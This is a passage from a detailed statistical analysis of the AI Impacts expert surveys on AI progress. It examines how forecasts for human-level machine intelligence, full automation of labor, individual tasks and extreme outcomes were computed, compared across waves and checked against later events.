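Under the old definition, the date depends on whichever task turns out to be hardest for machines, even if that task hardly matters. The newer definition avoids this problem by allowing for a few tasks that machines still can't do, and it gives respondents a clearer human standard to measure machines against. But it makes the 2019 results hard to compare with the rest of the series.

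The date for an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2019 survey and 2059 or 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 2019 date is not directly comparable with the other two, because it refers to an easier target and because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual forecasts with a different formula. A reader could remove the difference in formula by applying theirs to the public 2022 answers, but no calculation can show what the new sample surveyed in 2019 would have said about the old definition.

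The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022, but the 2019 figure may not be comparable with the other two. It comes from 373 people across both 2019 samples. Only 84 people from the 2016 survey replied, so at least three quarters of the 373 belonged to the new sample, which had read the easier definition. Machines that can do 90 percent of paid tasks may seem less dangerous than machines that beat humans at everything, which could account for the lower figure. Researchers may also have been less worried in 2019, or a different mix of them may have replied. The pooled median is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

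Comparing the new sample with the recontacted group doesn't isolate the effect of the new definition, because the groups differed in their members as well as in the wording they saw. Zhang and colleagues could have measured that effect by giving the old definition to a random half of the new sample. Grace and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale in the 2023 survey. They wanted to add research on bias in AI models to the examples of safety research, so they showed the new example to half of the respondents and the old list to the rest. They found no significant difference between the two halves and combined their answers.

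## Computing one forecast date and comparing it with 2016

The 2022 HLMI forecast is based on 461 usable answers of three numbers each. To get a single date, AI Impacts cleaned the answers, fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves. Choices in these steps can shift the date by a year or more, which matters because the HLMI date changed by only one or two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

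### Cleaning the answers

Counting one person's three numbers for one event as one answer, Grace and colleagues removed about 4 percent of the 5,218 answers about timing.

| Reason for removal | Answers |
|---|---|
| The probabilities fell as time went on | 92 |
| The answer was incomplete | 79 |
| The probabilities added up to 100, and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 |
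| No numeric year | 15 |
| No numeric probability | 6 |

The chance of HLMI within 20 years can't be lower than the chance within 10 years, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Someone who gives falling probabilities has probably divided 100 percent among the periods, as if asked which one HLMI will arrive in, so the team also looked for answers that add up to 100 percent. But someone who understood the question could also answer 10, 30 and 60 percent, so the team removed such an answer only when the same person had given falling probabilities in response to another question.

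This rule leaves some misread answers in the data. A respondent who makes the mistake and expects HLMI late might write 10, 30 and 60 percent, meaning them to add up to a 100 percent chance within 40 years, but the calculation treats the answer as a 60 percent chance. A respondent who makes the same mistake but expects HLMI early writes falling numbers, and the team removes the answer. Both cases make the combined date later. The effect is probably small, since the two rules removed only 119 answers. A team repeating the survey could avoid the problem by having the software reject falling probabilities and explain why.

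The team repaired some other answers. It deleted percent signs, and when someone had entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, it subtracted the year of the survey. It replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. In 2023 it replaced them with 100 million years instead and found that the size of this number did not affect the results.

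### From three answers to one curve

Each person's three numbers are points on a probability curve. To fill in the rest of the curve, the team used the gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the event happens within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ

Here Γ(k) is a number that depends only on k and ensures that the curve eventually rises to 1.

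For each respondent, a computer finds the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. In the 2016 study, Grace and colleagues did this by least squares, which means making the following sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

where p₁ is the probability that goes with t₁ years, and so on. The procedure is the same for both framings, because both produce three pairs of a year and a probability.

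A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly. For a respondent who expects a 10 percent chance of HLMI in 10 years, 50 percent in 30 years and 90 percent in 80 years, the closest gamma curve has a shape of about 1.8 and gives roughly 12, 49 and 92 percent at those dates.

The team then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

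The forecast date is the year in which the averaged curve, F̄, reaches 50 percent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this curve the "aggregate forecast". The team averages the probabilities at each date rather than averaging the dates themselves.

### An example with three people

Suppose that only three people answered, and that their curves all have a shape of 1. The gamma distribution then reduces to the exponential distribution, and the formula becomes

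F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the person's median, the number of years after which she thinks HLMI is as likely as not to exist. The three medians are 10, 30 and 100 years.

| | Within 10 years | Within 27.7 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with median 10 | 50.0% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| Person with median 30 | 20.6% | 47.3% | 90.1% |
| Person with median 100 | 6.7% | 17.5% | 50.0% |
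| Average | 25.8% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The averaged curve reaches 50 percent after about 27.7 years. The median of the three medians is 30 years, and their mean is 46.7 years. All three are legitimate summaries of the same opinions, so anyone comparing two surveys has to check that both used the same method.

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of extreme answers. If the most sceptical person had a median of 1,000 years instead of 100, the mean of the medians would rise to 347 years, but the combined forecast would rise only to about 35.6 years. If she said "never", it would reach its maximum of about 37.2 years, because one of three people can remove at most a third of the total probability. This is why it made no difference which very large number the team substituted for "never".

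The averaged curve is also more spread out than a typical person's, because it combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. In the example, the averaged curve reaches 10 percent after 3.3 years and 90 percent after 181 years, while the middle person's curve reaches those levels after 4.6 and 100 years.

The 2016 answers on full automation of labor show the same effect. The median answers were 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent. But the averaged curve reached 10 percent after 20 years and 50 percent after 122. So a combined forecast of "a 10 percent chance by 2029" does not mean the typical respondent would say 10 percent. The average would also be 10 percent if a fifth of the respondents gave a 50 percent chance and everyone else gave zero.

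### What the method assumes

The calculation gives every respondent the same weight, whether or not they have thought about the question before. It also treats the event as certain to happen eventually, because every gamma curve approaches 1 over time. A gamma curve fitted to three points therefore can't represent the view of a respondent who sees a 30 percent chance that machines will never do every task better than people.

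The choice of a gamma curve matters most when the combined date lies beyond the years that respondents considered. For example, a respondent in the fixed-years framing might give full automation of labor a 1 percent chance within 10 years, 3 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50 percent after about 200 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, fits them just as well but reaches 50 percent after about 360 years. The respondent gave no probabilities for anything beyond 50 years, so the date depends on which curve is used.

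The choice of formula matters little for the HLMI date. The fixed-years question asks about dates up to 40 years ahead, and the combined date is about 37 years away, so every curve from that framing has an answer near that date. The choice of formula could move the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by decades, because the combined date in 2022 was 142 years away and half of the respondents had answered for no more than 50 years ahead.

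In the 2016 study, Grace and colleagues also computed a confidence interval for the averaged curve. They drew 10,000 new samples from their respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the curve each time. The interval shows how much the result depends on which people happened to answer. It does not cover errors from the choice of formula, question wording, or differences between respondents and people who never replied.

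Different ways of summarising the same 2016 answers give dates up to four years apart. The averaged curve gives 2061. Zhang and colleagues calculated 2058, and Grace and colleagues compared Walsh's results with a date of 2057, which is apparently the median of the individual forecasts.

### HLMI: eight years shorter and one or two years earlier

The table gives the combined forecasts from the three waves, as Grace and colleagues report them in the journal paper. The 2016 counts are from before the data were cleaned.

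| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The first results page put a 50% chance of HLMI 36.6 years away, which AI Impacts rounded to 37 years, giving 2059. In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues explain that small code changes and better data cleaning later moved the date to 2060. Either date is fine to quote as long as the source is clear, but the correction was about as large as the remaining difference between the 2016 and 2022 forecasts.

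On the results page, AI Impacts described the HLMI timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. That is true of the waiting time, which fell from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the waiting time would have fallen by six years even if the date had stayed exactly the same:

change in waiting time = change in date − years between surveys

With the dates from the first page, this is −8 = −2 − 6. Researchers in 2022 expected HLMI two years earlier than researchers in 2016 had, or one year earlier with the corrected date. Six of the years in "eight years shorter" are the time that passed between the surveys, so the phrase does not mean that researchers moved their date eight years earlier.

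Opinion arguably shifted by more than two years. Someone who believed the 2016 forecast and then learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022 should have moved the date for an even chance later, because the earliest possibilities had dropped out. Even an unchanged date could therefore reflect a modest shift in opinion. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. A gamma curve through those two points gives about a 6 percent chance of HLMI by 2022. Ruling that out moves the date for an even chance to about 2065, around five years later than the 2022 forecast. This calculation is rough, and most of the 2022 respondents were not revising a forecast they had made in 2016.

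However, the date for a 10 percent chance of HLMI moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029. Respondents in 2022 seem to have thought HLMI less likely to arrive in the next few years, and more likely to arrive in the following decades, than respondents in 2016 did. If the field had simply come to expect faster progress, this date should have moved earlier too.

A change of one or two years is also too small to distinguish from chance. Grace and colleagues report a significance test for the change between 2022 and 2023, but not for the change between 2016 and 2022. The uncertainty in the change from 2022 to 2023 was about five years in either direction, even though the 2023 sample was much larger than the 2016 sample.

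A change in the mix of respondents could also explain a difference of this size. In 2016 the combined forecast was 30 years for people with a first degree from Asia and 74 years for people with one from North America. If the Asian group's share of respondents had risen by five percentage points and the North American group's had fallen by the same amount, the overall date would have come a year or two earlier without anyone changing their mind. No breakdown by region is available for 2022, so readers can't tell how much the mix changed. Anyone with region data for both surveys could recalculate the 2022 date using the 2016 mix.

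### Jobs moved later

The forecast for full automation of labor moved in the opposite direction. The waiting time grew from 122 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, so the expected date moved from 2138 to 2164. Both measures indicate slower automation. The date for a 10 percent chance also moved later, from 2036 to 2050.

The 2016 date sometimes appears as 2136 instead of 2138, including in the text of the journal paper. The two figures probably come from the 2016 study, where Grace and colleagues give 122 years in the main text and 120 in the abstract. The difference is small compared with the shift of 26 or 28 years that followed.

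That shift is uncertain, because the combined forecast for FAOL comes from 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and it lies far beyond the years covered by the fixed-years question. The evidence is too weak to conclude that researchers had become about 25 years more pessimistic about automation, but the FAOL answers don't support the claim that timelines had shortened.

The answers about single occupations are consistent with this. In 2016, the combined forecasts were that machines would match truck drivers in 2027, retail salespeople in 2031 and surgeons in 2053. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in the two later waves gave later dates for all three. Only the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier.

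### Most tasks moved later, partly because of the arithmetic

In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" and find that 15 moved later and 3 earlier. But the 2022 survey repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, and Grace and colleagues do not explain where the number 18 comes from.

The likely explanation is in the 2016 study, where Grace and colleagues drew a timeline of only the tasks they could describe accurately with a short label. Exactly 18 tasks are marked as appearing in it, so the later team probably compared its forecasts with the timeline rather than the full list. It could easily have included the other 14, because an appendix to the 2016 study gives a forecast for every task.

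The 18 tasks may be unrepresentative, even though the team did not choose them because of how their forecasts had moved. The 14 left out include writing simple Python code and all three tasks about answering factual questions, which are close to what large language models do. Forecasts for those tasks may have moved differently from forecasts for running a race or assembling LEGO. It's also unclear whether the count of 15 and 3 refers to the 2022 forecasts or the 2023 ones.

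A bigger problem is that some of these tasks could hardly have moved earlier. The fitted curves start from zero on the day of the survey, so the date for an even chance always comes out after that day, even if many respondents think a machine can already do the task. Four of the 18 tasks had 2016 forecasts that put the date in 2022 or before:

| Task | Years to an even chance, as of 2016 | Approximate date |
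|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 3.0 | 2019 |
| World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2019 or 2020 |
| Folding laundry | 5.6 | 2021 or 2022 |
| StarCraft | 6.0 | 2022 |

In the 2022 survey these four were almost certain to count as "later", whatever the respondents thought. Another eight tasks, including translation, transcribing speech and writing a high school essay, had 2016 dates between about 2024 and 2026. To count as "earlier", they had to be expected within roughly two to four years of the 2022 survey. A simple count of dates that moved earlier or later is therefore biased towards "later" for tasks that respondents in 2016 expected soon.

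Forecasts for tasks that had seemed distant in 2016 had room to move either way, and some moved much earlier. In 2016 the combined forecast was 33 years, or 2049, for writing a New York Times bestseller and about 34 years, or 2050, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. By 2023 respondents expected both within ten years. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems moved from about 2059 to 2045, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

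So the finding that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks moved later is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI in general. It mainly shows that near-term progress seemed slower to them in 2022 than they had expected, not whether machines had managed the tasks. A fairer comparison would use all 32 tasks, leave out those whose dates forecast in 2016 had already passed, and report the change in waiting time alongside the change in date.

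Timelines shortened between 2016 and 2022 only in the sense that the expected wait for HLMI fell, mostly because six years had passed. The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, and the dates for full automation, three of the four named occupations and most of the compared tasks moved later.

### The wording matters more than the six years

Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the framing of the question changed the 2016 HLMI forecasts, holding region, gender, seniority and citations constant. If the analysis compared the two framing groups directly, the result implies that people in the fixed-probabilities framing gave median waiting times about 29 percent shorter than those in the fixed-years framing. The evidence for this effect was modest (p = 0.044), and region had a much larger effect.

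In the 2023 sample, the forecast for an even chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years in the fixed-years framing. The published forecast was 24 years.

Giving both framings equal weight is reasonable, but the headline date then depends on the balance between the groups. If cleaning removed more answers from one framing, the combined date would shift towards the other. In 2023 the groups were close in size, with 875 and 837 usable answers. Anyone repeating the survey should publish these counts and a separate date for each framing, so that readers can check whether both dates moved in the same direction.

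The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is larger still. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Two possible reasons are the missing instruction about scientific progress and the series of questions about occupations. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two more, based on testing the questions. People may think of jobs as including physical work but not think of tasks that way. They may also take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

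The missing instruction seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The risk of disruption alone would delay the date of a 50% chance by a century only if respondents expected science to stall for a very long time or thought a lasting collapse quite likely. A more plausible explanation is that respondents misread the question as one about adoption, because people know that hospitals and courts change slowly. Part of the gap may also come from the fitting method, since the FAOL date depends heavily on how the curves continue beyond 50 years. No wave's data is enough to distinguish between these explanations.

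A future survey could test these explanations fairly cheaply. The organisers could give the instruction about scientific progress to a random half of the people who get the FAOL question, and ask some respondents about FAOL before asking about individual occupations. They could also ask a few people to explain their answers aloud, to learn whether they were thinking about physical work or about adoption.

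Until someone does this, an HLMI forecast should not be taken as the survey's overall view of when machines will replace human labor. AI Impacts warned on the first results page that its HLMI figure was likely to be low compared with an overall estimate, because the figure left out the FAOL answers. A combined date would fall between 2060 and 2164, depending on how much weight each question received.

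### The 2023 wave changed the picture

Between 14 and 16 months after the 2022 survey, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the HLMI date had moved by only one year.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether chance could explain the changes. The test compares trimmed means, which are averages calculated after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, so a few answers like "10,000 years" can't dominate the result. They applied it only to the fixed-probabilities framing.

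| | Fall in the trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 | 95 percent interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 years | 0.0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 years | 0.0052 |

Both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. These figures are waiting times, so a little over a year of each fall comes from the passage of time, but that is a small part of the total. The test does not show that the change was the same in the fixed-years framing. For HLMI, there is some indirect evidence that the fall was not confined to one framing, because the fixed-years forecast in 2023 was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022.

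The venues added in 2023 do not seem to explain the earlier HLMI date, because the date barely differed by where respondents had published.

Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both waves, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date came one year earlier. The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 years for this average, but a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. The average shift is clear even with the larger figure. When each task was tested separately, seven showed a significant change at the 5 percent level, all towards shorter waiting times. If nothing had changed, one or two would probably have done so by chance.

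The forecasts for some occupations changed more. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the trimmed mean for AI researchers fell by about 22 years, compared with 6 years for surgeons and 3.5 years for retail salespeople. It did not change noticeably for truck drivers.

The 2022 forecast for full automation also looks unusually late. It was 26 years later than the 2016 forecast and 48 years later than the 2023 forecast. Researchers may have become more doubtful and then changed their minds after ChatGPT, but a sample of 202 people could also have produced such a late date by chance.

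The 2023 data make the claim that timelines have shortened since 2016 much stronger. The date for an even chance of HLMI was 14 years earlier than in 2016, and the date for full automation was 22 years earlier. The 10 percent dates were still slightly later, by two years for HLMI and one for full automation. Anyone citing these surveys as evidence that researchers brought their forecasts forward should therefore cite the change between 2022 and 2023 and give the dates for both waves.

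## Checking the task forecasts against what has happened since

The 32 task forecasts are easier to check than the HLMI date, which may take decades to confirm or refute. The median respondent in 2022 expected AI to do all but one of the tasks within ten years, and by 2023 AI systems had apparently done several of them.

In the questionnaire from AI Impacts, a task is feasible if one of the richest labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Cost doesn't matter either, unlike in the HLMI definition. Under the questionnaire's definition, it is easier to show that a task is feasible than that it isn't. If a lab demonstrates a task in March 2023, the task was feasible by about March 2022. But a task that nobody has demonstrated may still be feasible, because perhaps nobody has tried it. For example, a lab might avoid imitating a famous singer for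 fear of a lawsuit.

### Eight of the tasks

Grace and colleagues show the combined 2022 dates for the tasks only as points on charts. The dates below are medians from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* in the magazine Asterisk. A median can differ from the combined forecast by several years. In the 2016 survey, the median for publishable theorems was 2066 and the combined forecast was about 2059. Alexander's 2016 medians match the answers to the fixed-probabilities question for all but one task, so his 2022 medians probably come from that framing too. It tends to give earlier dates.

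The verdicts come from Alexander and from Patrick Levermore, who worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Levermore graded the same 32 tasks in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

| Task | 2022 median | Condition | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2025 | Write concise, efficient, readable code for algorithms such as quicksort, given only a specification and some examples | Clearly met |
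| History essay | 2025 | Earn high grades in a high-school class and pass plagiarism detectors | Disputed |
| Putnam competition | 2027 | Do as well as the best human entrants | Not met |
| Song in an artist's style | 2027 | Experienced listeners can't tell it from a new song by that artist | Not met |
| Folding laundry | 2027 | Match the median clothing store employee in quality and speed | Not met |
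| Assembling LEGO | 2027 | Build any set from its pieces and instructions, using non-specialized robot hardware | Not met |
| 5 km race | 2032 | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets, using a bipedal robot body | Not met |
| Publishable theorems | 2037 | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, and also come up with the theorems | Not met |

These verdicts are more than three years old. Tasks not met in 2023 may have been met by 2026, so anyone using the table now needs to grade the last six tasks again.

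The exact wording of a task will often decide whether it counts as achieved. The theorem task requires a machine to generate and prove theorems routinely and autonomously, so one celebrated proof of a problem chosen by a mathematician is not enough. A long series of machine-written papers could qualify if the best journals of 2022 would have accepted them. Judging the Putnam task requires results on problems that the system cannot have seen in training, and those results must be compared with the top entrants' rather than typical ones. Building one LEGO set doesn't show that a robot can build any set. In the 5 km race, a robot has to beat the fastest runners, so finishing or beating amateurs is not enough.

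Short labels for the tasks can change these conditions. In Alexander's table, the laundry task is to fold "as well as the best humans", which is much harder than matching the median store employee. His label for the essay task omits the high grades, and Levermore's label for the race is "Beat a human in a 5km race". The graders may still have used the right standard, but checking their verdicts requires the full wording of the tasks.

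The essay task was the most openly disputed. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI could not yet do it. A commenter objected that teachers were already seeing suspiciously good work from students who used ChatGPT. Levermore cited a teacher who had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He also had ChatGPT write an essay on the questionnaire's example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution, and sent it to a friend who teaches history. She gave it 5 out of 9, which he called a strong pass but not quite a high mark. After GPT-4 came out, he wrote that it probably met the condition, though he had not looked into it in depth. Alexander counts the task as achieved in 2023.

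Even the Python task, on which the graders agree, is open to some argument. The system is supposed to have "only" a specification and examples, but a language model has seen quicksort many times in its training data. The same objection is stronger for the task of learning to sort very long lists "without being given the form of the solution", which both graders counted as met.

### Comparing the number expected with the number observed

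If AI achieves a task before the median date, that does not refute the forecast, which gave a 50% chance of it happening by then. A single result is weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy, so a fair test needs many tasks and the forecast probability of achieving each by a fixed date.

Suppose a survey gave six tasks the following chances of being feasible by the end of 2026, and consider two possible outcomes.

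| Invented task | Chance by end of 2026 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Met | Not met |
| B | 60% | Met | Not met |
| C | 50% | Not met | Not met |
| D | 30% | Met | Met |
| E | 20% | Not met | Met |
| F | 10% | Not met | Met |

The expected number of tasks met is the sum of the probabilities:

0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.5

Three tasks are met in each outcome, so the forecasters got the overall pace about right in both. In the second outcome, however, they were wrong about which tasks would come first. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between each task's forecast probability and its result, which counts as 1 if the task was met and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasters score about 0.17 in the first outcome and about 0.53 in the second.

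AI tasks are not independent, because one new language model can make several of them feasible at once. If they were independent, the number met would typically differ from 2.5 by about one, and five or six would be a real surprise. Given the dependence, a count that high may come from a single surprising event.

The date of the check also matters, because a check made soon after the survey can find tasks that were achieved earlier than forecast but not tasks that are late. The earliest 2022 median was 2024, for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, so no task could have been late in 2023.

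Looking only at tasks whose median date has passed avoids this problem but leaves few to examine. By October 2026 there were five: Angry Birds, StarCraft, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, simple Python code and the history essay. Alexander counted the last three as met by 2023. If the forecasts were good, about half of such tasks would be met by their median dates, so at least three out of five is not surprising.

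A much larger group of forecasts, 16 of the 32, has a median date in the summer of 2027, exactly five years after the survey. Another six have medians exactly ten years after it. Because so many tasks share the same round number, the forecasts barely rank them. For example, the Putnam, LEGO, laundry and fake Taylor Swift song tasks all have the same median.

### How the 2016 forecasts did

Levermore applied this method to the 2016 answers. He estimated from the medians that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey, and judged that ten were. He counted demonstrations up to February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, because a task can be feasible up to a year before it is publicly demonstrated.

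The respondents' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Levermore concluded that they had been fairly accurate. He had first reported a score of 0.19, then changed his verdicts on two tasks, so the score depends noticeably on a few judgement calls. He also rounded most of the probabilities down instead of fitting a curve, a choice he thought was unfair to the respondents.

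The score is weaker evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 31 percent chance would have scored 0.215, almost as good. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31 percent was the right figure, so the respondents deserve credit for estimating the overall share of tasks well. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests the respondents had some skill at telling the tasks apart, but he ran the shuffle only once.

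Alexander also thought the 2016 respondents had done well. He counted six tasks that came earlier than the median and six that came later, though his table seems to show seven or eight late ones. His verdicts are not fully independent of Levermore's, because he commented on a draft of Levermore's post.

The result depends heavily on the definition of "feasible". Nine tasks had 2016 medians of 2022 or earlier, and by Alexander's dates only one, winning at poker, had happened by its median year. If a demonstration can come up to a year after the task becomes feasible, then grouping images, sorting lists and answering simple factual questions were also on time. The total would then be four out of nine, about what good forecasts would produce.

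### How the 2022 forecasts did

Alexander was much harsher about the 2022 forecasts. He counted nine tasks as achieved by 2023, all before their median forecast dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being achieved that early.

It means little that all nine were early, because none could have been late. The number of early tasks is more informative, because if none of the 32 tasks had much more than a 10 percent chance of happening by 2023, respondents expected about three at most, well below nine. But three of the nine had happened before the survey, and Alexander's judges credited five of the other six to one system, ChatGPT.

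The three earlier ones were poker, grouping images and simple Python code. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the condition. The median respondent in 2022 still forecast the task for 2027. Alexander considers whether people were confused by a question about something that had already happened. He tests this with the five tasks whose conditions ChatGPT met about four months after the survey closed. Respondents could not have taken those for trick questions, but their median forecasts still ranged from four to ten years.

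Alexander says that the right answer for those five was a few months. By the survey's definition it was zero, because a leading lab managed the tasks in less than a year. The same is true of the history essay if GPT-4 met the condition. If his verdicts are right, all nine tasks were already feasible when AI Impacts asked about them, and the respondents misjudged what the best labs could already do more than how fast AI would progress.

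The verdicts may be too generous. One task credited to ChatGPT was to answer factual questions better than an expert, using answers found on the internet, but ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released. A lab could probably have added a search tool within a year, which is enough for feasibility, but it is less clear whether the answers would have been better than an expert's. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent on two tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, which are marked as met in the table for 2016 and as unmet in the one for 2022.

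The 2023 survey provides another check, because its respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. If they thought the nine tasks had already been achieved, their estimated waiting times should have fallen to almost nothing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant fall for only two of the nine: answering open-ended questions and answering questions with no settled answer. The average wait for the history essay, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 1.2 years. That is about the time between the surveys, so the expected date hardly moved.

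The researchers may have read the conditions more strictly than Alexander's judges did, assumed that a survey about the future would not include finished tasks, or answered without much thought. Alexander favours an explanation close to the last one. He suggests that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and would choose the same one in any year. The many medians of exactly five and ten years fit this explanation, but they would also appear if people had thought carefully and rounded their answers.

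He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected the tasks to be met and the actual order. This is limited evidence against the forecasts, because half of the tasks had the same median and most had not yet been met when he did the calculation. A better test would use the full probabilities in the public data, with graders who agree on how to read each condition before they see the forecasts.

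### What this implies for the HLMI date

The task record gives some reason to think that the 2022 HLMI date was too late. If researchers underestimated what labs could already do, they probably overestimated how much work remained. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier in the next survey. This is consistent with researchers correcting that mistake after seeing ChatGPT, but the publicity around ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

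This is weak evidence, because HLMI depends on the tasks that are hardest for machines. Most of the tasks that graders said AI could do by 2023 involved language, code or images. Levermore judged that progress since 2016 had been faster than respondents expected in text and code, but slower in games and robotics. He also warned that accuracy on near-term questions might be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones.

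Alexander's explanation also fits the task forecasts better than the HLMI forecast. If respondents had repeated the 45-year wait from 2016, the 2022 date for HLMI would have been 2067. It was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 date from 2016. So respondents did not just push HLMI back as time passed, though a stable date can still be wrong.

Even if every task were achieved on its forecast date, that would not establish when HLMI will arrive. The latest median on the task list is 2037, more than twenty years before the combined forecast for HLMI. Respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029, the first date in that forecast that anyone can check. If HLMI has not arrived by then, that will be consistent with the forecast and also with forecasts that put it a century later.

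## Reading the answers about extreme outcomes, extinction and safety research

Events cannot yet confirm or refute what respondents expected HLMI to do to humanity, so readers can only examine what the answers mean and whether they are consistent with each other. The question about five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI is a good starting point because every respondent received it. The table compares the 559 answers from 2022 with those from 2016, in percent.

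| Impact | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2016 mean | 2022 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20 | 10 | 27 | 24 |
| On balance good | 25 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The 2016 medians come from the original study by Grace and colleagues, and the other figures from AI Impacts.

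The 2022 medians add up to only 60 percent because the person in the middle for one outcome is usually not the person in the middle for another, so the column does not show a typical researcher's forecast. The means add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, and can be read as a single combined forecast. The two good outcomes had a combined mean probability of 50 percent in 2022 and the two bad ones 31 percent, compared with 57 and 23 percent in 2016. Researchers as a group still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but by a smaller margin.

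Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so these percentages apply only if it does. If someone gives an extremely bad impact a 10 percent chance under that assumption, and thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing, their overall chance that HLMI will arrive and turn out extremely badly is 5 percent. The question also sets no deadline. A headline such as "researchers see a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity" leaves out the assumption about HLMI and equates extremely bad outcomes with extinction, which is only an example in the question.

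### A higher mean with the same median

The median for an extremely bad impact was 5 percent in both years, while the mean rose from 9 to 14 percent. Ten invented answers show how this can happen:

| | Answers, in percent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Second survey | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 27, 80 | 5 | 14 |

Eight of the ten answers are the same in both surveys. The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it would stay at 5 even if the two highest answers rose to 100.

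The real answers changed in a similar way. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad impact at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent (about 50 people) in 2022. If these respondents gave 70 percent on average in both years, they added about 2 points to the 2016 mean and about 6 points to the 2022 mean, which would account for most of the rise in the mean.

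In 2023, with nearly five times as many answers, the mean fell back to 9 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a five-point change. If the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for a mean of 559 answers would be less than 1 point. The 2022 sample may have contained unusually many worried people. Some researchers could instead have become very worried and then calmed down within about 15 months, but that seems less plausible because public concern about AI grew during that time.

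Giving 2059 as the HLMI date and 5 percent as the risk figure, as the survey's two main findings, combines two different methods. AI Impacts got the date by averaging everyone's probabilities, while the 5 percent is a median. Averaging the answers to the outcome question gives 14 percent. The median is also a reasonable summary, because it describes the researcher in the middle and a few extreme answers can't move it.

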